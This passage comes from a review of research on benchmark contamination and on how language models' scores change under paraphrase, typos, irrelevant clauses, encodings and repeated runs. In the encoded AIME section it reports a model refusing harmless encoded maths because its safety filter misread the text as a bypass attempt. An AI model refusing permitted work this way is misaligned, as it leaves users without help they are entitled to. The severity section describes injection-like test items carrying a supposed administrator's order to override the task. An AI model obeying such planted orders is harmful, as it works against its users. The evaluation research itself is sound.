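A valid paraphrase lowers fidelity if the clean model is sensitive to wording. For example, a model might correctly answer a question about the boiling point of water but fail when the question is phrased unusually. The paraphrase has exposed a real weakness in the model, yet the failure counts against the transformation. Sun and colleagues accept that low fidelity does not prove that an item is bad. They treat it as a reason for people to check, and they found some faulty items this way. Still, anyone who builds a dynamic benchmark to measure robustness should expect fidelity below 1 for brittle models and not try to maximise it.

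Fidelity also depends on how many items the model gets right. If a model scores 80% on two unrelated tests, its results will match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of randomly paired items, so a fidelity of 0.68 would be no better than chance. For a model that scores 50%, the chance level is 0.50. The problem is worst on RepliQA. The published gains and losses suggest that the clean models got only about 3% of its questions right, so even unrelated questions of the same difficulty would have a fidelity of about 0.94. The figure of 0.962 for translation into Chinese therefore mostly reflects questions that the models got wrong both before and after translation. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would make the benchmarks easier to compare.

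Resistance has a similar weakness, because it equals 1 whenever a model gets every question wrong both before and after contamination, or every question right both times. Some of the high values for new questions could come from items that are too easy or too hard to show a change.

Training on test items can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as with item 2 in the example. On the unchanged GSM8K, mild contamination altered 25.2% of the results but raised the average score by 11.5 points, so about 18.4% of the results went from wrong to right and 6.8% from right to wrong. The losses are hardly a sign of memorisation, but each one lowers resistance as much as a gain does. A third copy of each model, trained only on the 20,000 general examples, would have shown how much of the change came from the extra training.

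Some changes may be due to chance. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran the same clean model twice on GSM8K, sampling one answer per question each time. The two runs disagreed on 19% of the questions. When each run sampled 50 answers per question, the share of correct answers to a question differed between runs by only 0.041 on average. Sampling randomness does not affect the multiple-choice results of Sun and colleagues, who took the most probable option as the answer, but it could affect free-form answers.

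Hou and colleagues study a different remedy, LNE-blocking, which interferes with how a contaminated model generates its answers and leaves the questions unchanged. How well it appears to work depends heavily on the measure. Without it, a contaminated Llama-2-7B scored 0.324 above the clean model on average, and LNE-blocking cut this gap to 0.021. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average, and the method had pushed scores too low on some questions and left them too high on others. When measured regardless of direction, the average gap fell only from 0.379 to 0.188, so about half of the distortion remained.

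Comparing individual questions is not enough if the clean model is weak. Hou and colleagues calculated the result for a hypothetical remedy that makes the model fail every question. Its average gap was 0.219, better than with no remedy, because the clean model also failed most of the questions. They therefore group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. The hypothetical remedy then ranks last. The same adjustment would suit the RepliQA results.

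### Fine-tuning compared with pretraining

Sun, Wang and colleagues contaminated finished models by *fine-tuning* them, that is, training them further on a small set of examples. Web pages that contain test items usually enter the training data earlier, during *pretraining*, when a model learns from a huge body of text. In the "mild" mixture, test items made up 11% to 17% of the training examples, depending on the benchmark. They would be a tiny fraction of a normal pretraining corpus, and the model would then train on much more text.

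*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports inserting whole benchmarks partway through the pretraining of OLMo, an open model. The accuracy of the version with 7 billion parameters rose by an average of 17 percentage points at first, but the effect faded considerably as training continued. Testing a model straight after fine-tuning it on benchmark questions therefore probably overstates how much it would retain from questions that happened to appear early in pretraining.

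In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH is a *generative* evaluation, in which the model has to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. Up to about 10 copies had little effect on scores, but around 100 copies raised scores to near the maximum.

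The team then reworded the problems in one version of the test and changed the numbers in another. The gains vanished in both. No model got more than 0.04% of the altered problems right, however many copies it had seen. Transformation, even simple rewording, appears to have worked completely here, which seems to contradict the results from fine-tuning.

Model size probably explains much of the difference. The clean models could solve almost none of these problems, so the contaminated ones had only memorised text to rely on. A more capable model can recognise a reworded version of a problem it has seen. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned three larger models, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, on paraphrases of half of the GSM8K test set and tested them on the originals. By their measure, the distortion was still 70% to 89% as large as after training on the exact items. Some of this distortion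 may come from the fine-tuning itself, but rewording clearly gave far from complete protection.

Schaeffer and colleagues found other factors that can shrink the effect of contamination. Training contaminated models for longer on fresh text removed some of their advantage. At a high sampling temperature, heavily contaminated models made small random departures from the memorised solution and often failed to recover. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut their scores by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated models. Long solutions were also harder to reproduce than short ones. A contaminated model might therefore appear uncontaminated on a generative test because of the evaluator's settings.

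Contamination does happen late in training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a recent open model. In the data for the model's final training stage, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error. Fine-tuning imitates such cases reasonably well, but it is less like contamination from stray test items in an early web crawl.

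### New questions about related facts

In *JudgeAgent*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a transformation that moves further from the seed item. JudgeAgent first asks a model a batch of benchmark questions. It then follows links between the people, diseases or other entities in those questions to find related reference texts, and GPT-4.1 writes new questions from those texts. If the model does well, the next question is harder. After a question about one abdominal injury, for example, the model might get one about a different injury with similar symptoms.

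The researchers fine-tuned three models on items from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and MultiHop-RAG, which asks questions about news articles. To reduce noise, they put each question to a model five times and took the majority result. Accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points, with ranges covering three rounds of new questions:

| Model | MedQA: original | MedQA: new | MultiHop-RAG: original | MultiHop-RAG: new |
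|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +20.3 | −4.4 to −1.9 | +39.7 | +0.6 to +1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.8 | −6.8 to −5.0 | +32.7 | −6.0 to −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8.3 | 0.0 to +0.3 | +42.6 | +3.3 to +6.0 |

Almost none of the benefit of training on the originals carried over. This agrees with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which newly written questions were highly resistant to contamination. Scores dropped by up to 7 points, which suggests that the fine-tuning also did some damage.

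The adjustable difficulty makes the result less certain. JudgeAgent's scoring rule gives a model a hard new question if it answers all three seed questions in a batch correctly, and an easy one if it answers only one correctly. If each model received its own new questions, the contaminated copies would have faced harder ones, which could hide part of their advantage. Giving both copies the same fixed set would remove this doubt. Unsurprisingly, learning one medical fact also does little to help a model answer questions about other facts. The new questions avoid contamination because they test different knowledge, so a score on them cannot simply replace a score on the original benchmark.

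### Near-duplicates in real training data

A variant of a test item can also end up in training data by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For example, a Python exercise about flattening a nested list is a semantic duplicate of a test item with the same task, even if the two share hardly any wording.

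Researchers compared test items with all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and used language models to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Olmo 3's developers had cleaned the data with a standard overlap check, but none of the checks the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Yang, Chiang and colleagues had warned of this weakness three years earlier, after finding that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlapped with two popular pretraining sets.

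To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote duplicates of half of the items in each of three benchmarks and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark:

| Duplicates | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), regenerated | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
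| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by 20 points on items it had never seen in any form. The researchers call this *shallow generalisation*, because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not beyond it. Training on corpus texts that were only similar to MuSR items produced no such gain. The researchers also tested a more realistic rate of duplication, based on their estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP item. At that rate, duplicates of MuSR items raised three models' scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training.

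The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The related benchmark for MuSR is so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing, which could have hidden a modest improvement in reasoning. Olmo 3 may also have picked up useful habits from the worked solutions in the training examples, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. For MBPP, the model improved more on the related benchmark, HumanEval, than on MBPP itself, which looks like a real gain in programming skill.

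The MuSR result is a serious problem for dynamic benchmarks because every good answer-preserving variant is a semantic duplicate of its seed item. Publishing one round of variants therefore gives developers training material for the next. Holding back some item families does not fully solve this, because a model can improve on the held-back families by training on the published ones.

### Training on the generator

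When a program generates the test items, developers can train a model on its output without waiting for a round of the benchmark to be published. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators of algebra problems, logic puzzles, games and other tasks, for both training and evaluation. A model can train on millions of problems from a generator and then be tested on problems from the same generator, with no problem repeated.

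*Executable Functional Abstractions* (2025) describes programs that generate variants of hard problems from MATH. When the researchers added one correctly solved variant to Llama-3.1-8B's prompt, without training the model, its pass rate on other variants from the same program rose by 16.65% on average.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how far such gains extend. They built 40 problem templates with adjustable difficulty and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems at a time. After training on the two easiest levels, the model gained 61 percentage points on new logic-grid puzzles at those levels and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points on new problems at those levels but only 8 on harder ones. On greatest common divisor problems, its accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

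Training rarely helped on problems that required a new combination of skills or a new strategy. The researchers trained the model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after practice with whole numbers and with polynomial roots. It improved on each skill but rarely on the combination. On problems that looked familiar but needed a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. In one case, finding the rank of a matrix, the untrained model had done fairly well, and training made it worse.

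Memorised answers cannot explain an improvement on fresh variants, and the gains on harder logic puzzles suggest that the model had learned a procedure that works. This skill is often narrow, and the model may know the right steps for one template with little understanding of when they apply. Practising on a benchmark's generator is legitimate preparation if the benchmark is meant to measure only that type of problem. The score becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of general mathematical reasoning, or use it to compare a model that has practised with one that has not.

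Training on generated problems can also help models in other domains. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), models trained on generated integration problems improved on five benchmarks outside that domain, including GPQA-Diamond, a science test, and a version of CRUXEval, the test of reasoning about code. Fitting a template for integrals could not have produced these gains. The training may have taught the models to work more carefully or to make better use of knowledge they already had.

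Evaluators therefore have to test each time whether a gain comes from skill or from fitting the templates, and new variants from the generator used for practice cannot distinguish the two. They could withhold some of the templates, which is more informative than withholding random draws from templates that developers already have. They could also follow the advice of Spiesberger and colleagues and report results on a related benchmark where the model scores well above chance. If practice raises the score on the generator's problems by 30 points but does not raise scores on the withheld templates or the related benchmark, most of the gain probably comes from fitting the templates.

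## Released models on original and transformed text questions

Researchers can compare a released model's scores on original and transformed questions even without a copy of the model that wasn't trained on the originals. The best-known such comparison is GSM-Symbolic (2024), whose results are still disputed.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 variants from each of their 100 templates, with new names and numbers. This gave them 50 test sets, each with one variant of every original question. They tested 25 models: four from OpenAI and 21 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) with at most 27 billion parameters. Six of them had these scores, in per cent:

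| Model | 100 originals | Variants, average | Standard deviation across sets | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues' full results show that 22 of the 25 models did worse on the variants and three did better, although they report that every model did worse. One of the three gains is probably a copying error. The base version of Llama3-8B appears to improve from 61% to 74.6%, but its figures for the variants are identical to those of the instruction-tuned version, including the standard deviation. Four other pairs of models share their figures in the same way, so there are at most 20 separate results.

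When only the names changed, the models scored about as well as on the originals, and their scores varied less from set to set than when the numbers changed. Memorisation could explain this, because a remembered answer stays right when the names change but not when the numbers do. Ordinary arithmetic errors could also explain it, if the new numbers are harder to calculate with.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute rate drops after 10 minutes. A longer version adds a second drop after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. From the ordinary variants to the longest versions, Gemma2-9B-it fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview rose slightly to 94.0%. The longer questions usually need more steps, so lower scores on them are not evidence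 of brittleness or memorisation.

### Chance and larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied between sets at all. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that chance alone would produce this much variation. If a model has a 79% chance of getting any question right, its scores on random sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 percentage points. Gemma2-9B's actual standard deviation was smaller, at 3.0 points, because every set uses the same 100 templates, some of which are consistently easy or hard. The best and worst of 50 random draws typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 13 points here. The spread does show that models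 solve some variants of a question and fail others, but arithmetic slips could cause that as easily as poor reasoning.

Whether the average drop is significant depends on whether the score on the original questions is treated as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it as exact when they compare it with the scores on the 50 sets. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and by this method the standard error of that drop is 3.38 / √50, or about 0.5 points. Ivanova and colleagues instead treat the 100 originals as a sample of possible questions, which gives the original score a standard error of about 3.2 points. The same drop is then not significant. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but think extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

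Mirzadeh and colleagues' test does not account for chance in the single set of originals, and Ivanova and colleagues' test does not account for originals and variants sharing templates. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed for both by giving each template its own level of difficulty and resampling whole templates. They re-ran 20 of the open-weight models and found a significant change in eight, before any correction for testing so many models. Chance alone would produce about one significant change, so some of the drops are probably real. The other 12 models may also do slightly worse on the variants, since 100 originals are too few to detect a drop of a few points reliably.

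The new numbers are also larger than the old ones. One published template, about a child's toys, draws totals between 100 and 500, so it can never reproduce the original question, which has 62 toys. In their ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect from the models' results on plain addition. The published ranges would lower Phi-3.5-mini's success rate on this template by 4.5 points compared with ranges that include the original values, close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the estimate is only 0.8 points.

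Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. They measured the arithmetic load of a question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so a question that mentions 8, 40 and 300 has a load of 0.90 + 1.60 + 2.48 = 4.98. Once they allowed for this load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found little increase in the number of digits in the answers, although they acknowledge widening some ranges slightly to get enough valid variants.

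GSM-Symbolic shows a real drop in accuracy for some small models from 2024, though part of the drop comes from harder arithmetic. It is poor evidence for the paper's broader suggestion that language models cannot reason, especially since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points.

### The irrelevant clause

The paper's most striking result is far too large to be due to chance, so the statistical dispute hardly affects it. Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that sound relevant but should not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

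The paper reports drops of up to 65% on the new questions. This figure is in percentage points and is measured from scores on the full GSM8K test set, where Phi-3-mini scored 83.7%. The ordinary variants are a fairer baseline because they also have new names and numbers. Against that baseline, Phi-3-mini lost 62.7 points, GPT-4o 31.8 and o1-preview 15.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues then added eight solved variants of the same question, without the clause, to the prompt. This barely helped some models, but a few that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved considerably.

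Some of the clauses could be read as relevant. One question asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation does not affect the gold answer, but a reader could reasonably assume it matters, since school problems rarely include useless facts.

Later results on the same 100 seed questions suggest that models differ greatly in how easily irrelevant text distracts them. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) inserted irrelevant sentences and gave more weight to items whose text had changed more. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98.0% on the original questions to 96.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 94.3% to 94.7%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. Irrelevant clauses had also lowered GPT-4o mini's score in the 2024 test, from 91.7% to 54.1%. The two newer models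 may be better at ignoring distractions, but Golsefid's sentences may also be easier to ignore than the 2024 test's clause about five small kiwis, which invites a subtraction.

### New questions and new methods

A template keeps the structure of the original problem, so a model that memorised the solution steps can still use them. GSM1k, a 2024 benchmark, avoids this by using entirely new questions, written by people to match GSM8K in style and complexity. The questions were not released publicly. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that scores higher on GSM8K has probably benefited from seeing it or similar questions in training. According to Golsefid, the GSM1k study attributed part of the drop in scores to memorisation.

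GSM1k's questions have no individual counterparts in GSM8K, so if the new set is slightly harder overall, every model will appear a little contaminated. Differences between models are therefore more informative than the average gap. If two models score the same on GSM1k but one scores five points higher on GSM8K, a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot easily explain the extra five points.

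MATH-Perturb, from 2025, edits competition problems in two ways. Simple edits keep the original method of solution, and hard edits break it. As an illustration, the equation *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 can be solved by factoring it into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) = 0. Changing it to *x*² − 7*x* + 12 = 0 is a simple edit, because factoring still works and gives 3 and 4. Replacing the 0 in the original equation with 2ˣ is a hard edit, because factoring no longer helps to find the only solution, *x* = 1. A model that has learned to factor every such expression would solve the simple version but fail on the hard one.

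A lower score on the hard version does not prove that the model was repeating a familiar method, because a person might also find that version harder. The model's written solution can be better evidence. If the model factors the left-hand side and answers 2 and 3, it has used the old method on a problem where that method no longer works.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Brittlebench provides results for newer models. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 changes. Six alter words, for example with typos or runs of extra spaces. Three pad the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end, three add context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and three paraphrase the question. The table shows accuracy on the unchanged questions, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the loss in percentage points from the most harmful change of each kind:

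| Model | Unchanged | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

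These are worst cases. Averaged over all six word-level changes, the loss is 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. Extra spaces lower Claude's score most, and typos lower GPT-5's most. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate uncertainty. For word-level changes, the 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so it is unclear which model handles such noise better.

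Paraphrasing the questions lowered GPT-5's score much more than it lowered the scores of Claude and the Qwen models, which lost little. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and if it had spoiled many of the questions, the other models should have lost points too. The cause is more likely GPT-5 itself or the way it was set up. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and on the unchanged questions it scored lower than even the small Qwen3-4B, which reached 75.7%. The results may therefore not apply to GPT-5 when it has more time to reason.

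Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions with typos, extra spaces or missing small words. Reasoning raised its overall accuracy, but these changes still lowered accuracy by an average of 2.38 points, only slightly less than the 2.79 points lost without reasoning.

Some of the larger losses come from answer format. With solved examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below the result of guessing among four or five options, so it must often have failed to produce an answer the scoring program could read. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the damaged words into its code, which then no longer ran. Only Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B were tested on HumanEval and GSM8K, the two tests without answer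 options. On GSM8K, added context raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%, so the standard prompt had probably not brought out its full ability.

Typos also affected a more recent OpenAI model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words in four benchmarks that test reading, common sense and maths. GPT-5.4's average accuracy changed as follows:

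| Setting | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| With reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

These are large losses for such light noise, and reasoning made them worse. Some of the typos may have changed the meaning of the questions, since the procedure alters a random character in each selected word. If it also selects numbers, a swap can turn 48 into 84, which makes the gold answer wrong. Brittlebench avoids this in maths benchmarks by protecting equations and mathematical expressions from typos.

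The size of the effect of typos is also inconsistent within the paper. Swapping characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 28 points in the main test, but by 1 point in a follow-up with the same share of damaged words. Filler words such as "um" barely affected the open-weight models in either test, so longer prompts do not explain the harm from typos.

### Encoded competition problems

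*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. A program can undo each change exactly, whereas typos can destroy information. One of the milder changes inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, mix two problems together word by word, or write the text in a zigzag across several lines. The prompt explains how to decode the text when this is not obvious.

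GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open-weight models lost up to 54% on average and failed every problem under some changes. The direction of the text alone could make a large difference. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran down and up the columns. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 16% to about 1%.

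GPT-5.4's score fell less under these encodings than under occasional typos in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The two experiments used different questions and settings, but the decoding rule probably explains part of the difference. A model that follows the rule recovers the exact problem, but a model reading typos may have to guess the original word or number.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to process encoded text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify such prompts as attempts to bypass its safeguards. They count refusals as failures, which is reasonable for a user who needs an answer, but it means the score doesn't measure Claude's mathematical ability.

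For the open-weight models, the scores reflect both the ability to decode the text and the ability to solve the problem. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but it still adds work. Models could write at most 32,000 tokens, and an answer that reached this limit counted as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems, so many of its attempts may have reached the limit. The limit is less likely to explain Qwen3-30B's failure on the column version, where it wrote only 13,000 tokens on average.

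Golikov and colleagues removed decoding from the comparison by giving the models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem when they had to solve others first. A long stretch of earlier working can therefore lower accuracy even when the text needs no decoding.

The benchmark offers little protection against memorisation. The 2024 and 2025 problems were public long before the 2026 models appeared, and a model that decodes a problem recovers its original wording. GPT-5.4's steady scores are evidence that it can decode text and still answer correctly, but it may have memorised some of the answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

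### Five levels of severity

Golsefid graded seven kinds of change in five levels, because a test at a single strength cannot show how much change a model tolerates. For most kinds, a program measures how much the text changed and assigns the level from that, even if the item was generated for a different level. Of 5,673 generated items, 4,473 passed automatic checks.

Golsefid defines a model's *collapse point* as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the originals. For o4-mini, which solved 98.0% of the originals, the threshold is 78.4%. The four models had these collapse points, with a dash where accuracy stayed above the threshold at every level:

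| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typos and similar noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Longer context | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Golsefid concludes that the point of collapse depends on the kind of change. However, each kind has its own scale of levels, so a level-5 paraphrase may be milder than level-5 noise. Comparing models on the same kind of change is safer. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4-mini, which was much weaker on the original questions, did not collapse at any level. A single average over all the changes would hide this difference.

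The rows for conflicting instructions and unanswerable questions need more careful interpretation. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a supposed administrator's order to override the task, and the gold answer is right only if the model should ignore them all. But a user who adds an instruction may well want the model to follow it, so some of these failures may be reasonable readings of the prompt.

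The five levels of unanswerable question are five different types, and the correct response to each is to point out the problem. Level 1 questions lack essential information, and all four models pointed this out more than 90% of the time. Level 5 questions have an impossible premise, which the three models from OpenAI and Google pointed out only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 47% for Phi-4-mini. GPT-4o mini judged all of these responses, including its own, and Golsefid had no human ratings to check those judgements against.

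### Looking for the cause

A drop between originals and variants shows that a model is sensitive to a change, but finding out why takes further tests, some of which don't require the training data. Długosz and colleagues tried four new prompts on the eight models with a significant drop on GSM-Symbolic. Two of the prompts asked for a Python function, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop was no longer significant with these two prompts but remained significant with the two in ordinary language, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma-2B's drop remained significant after a simple rewording of the solved examples, but not when the examples listed the given quantities first, so this model may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to.

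Two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not fully explain it. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that these models were reproducing patterns from their training data. They inferred this by elimination, and they acknowledge that a model may also be extremely sensitive to the format of a prompt. A prompt can also remove a drop by making the original questions harder, which leaves the cause unknown.

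Open weights let researchers change a model's internal representations. A typo often makes a model split a word into unusual fragments. Zhu and colleagues replaced the representations of such fragments in Llama-3.1-8B with similar ones from text without typos. On 100 GSM8K questions with typos, accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on the clean questions. The fragments therefore seem to cause part of the drop in accuracy, whether or not the model had memorised any of the questions.

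Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-5 or Claude. GPT-5 scored 5.66 points lower on paraphrased questions, which could be due to memorised wording, the minimal reasoning setting, or both. Running the same paraphrases with more reasoning would show how much the setting matters, but not whether the model had memorised the questions.

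## Whether a model gets every variant right

Most of the comparisons so far average over variants, so a model can score well even if it fails one variant of many items. Someone who relies on a model for routine work may care more about whether it ever fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 easy items in 136 families, each made up of a seed item and three variants. Images are used in 79 families. One item asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all at Google, ran 18 models six times on every item, without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers.

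### Scores for repeated runs and whole families

Suppose a model gets an item right in *c* of *n* runs, and someone picks *k* of those runs at random. The chance that at least one of them is right is pass@*k*, and the chance that all of them are right is pass^*k*:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Take an item that a model gets right in five of six runs. Any four of the runs include at least three right ones, so pass@4 is 1. There are 15 ways to choose four runs, and 5 of them avoid the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. The ordinary single-try accuracy, pass@1, is 5/6, or 0.83. (A model with a true success rate of 5/6 would get four runs in a row right 48% of the time. The estimate of 0.33 is too low for this item, but such errors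 average out over many items.)

The family versions use *k* runs of each of the four items. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 runs is right. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right, which is the product of the four items' pass^4 scores. If a model gets three items right every time and the fourth in five of six runs, its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 0.33.

| Model | One run (pass@1) | Four runs of one item (pass^4) | All 16 runs (family pass^4) |
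|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 85.8% when all 16 answers must be right. All 18 models score at least 98.5% on family pass@4, and Kelly and colleagues conclude from this that models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks. But family pass@4 is very lenient, because a model that can never count the mugs in three of the pictures still gets full marks if it always succeeds on the fourth.

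Much of the drop from the first column to the last would occur even if a model's failures were independent. A model with a 97.5% chance of passing each of four unrelated items would pass all four 90.4% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's family score is only two points higher than that. For the top 12 models, family scores were 2 to 8 points above what independent failures would produce. Failing one item in a family is therefore only a weak sign that a model will fail the others.

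Claude Fable 5.2 classified the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and got 72%, but no humans checked the labels. In another 8% of wrong answers, the tested model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Some of these errors may come from memorisation. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

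### Different variants or repeated runs

A model can fail a family because one variant gives it trouble or because it makes occasional random mistakes on all of them. Suppose model A always gets three items right and has a one-in-three chance on the fourth, while model B has a five-in-six chance on every item:

| Chance of success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a random item | 83% | 83% |
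| Four runs of the same random item | 75% | 48% |
| One run of each of the four items | 33% | 48% |
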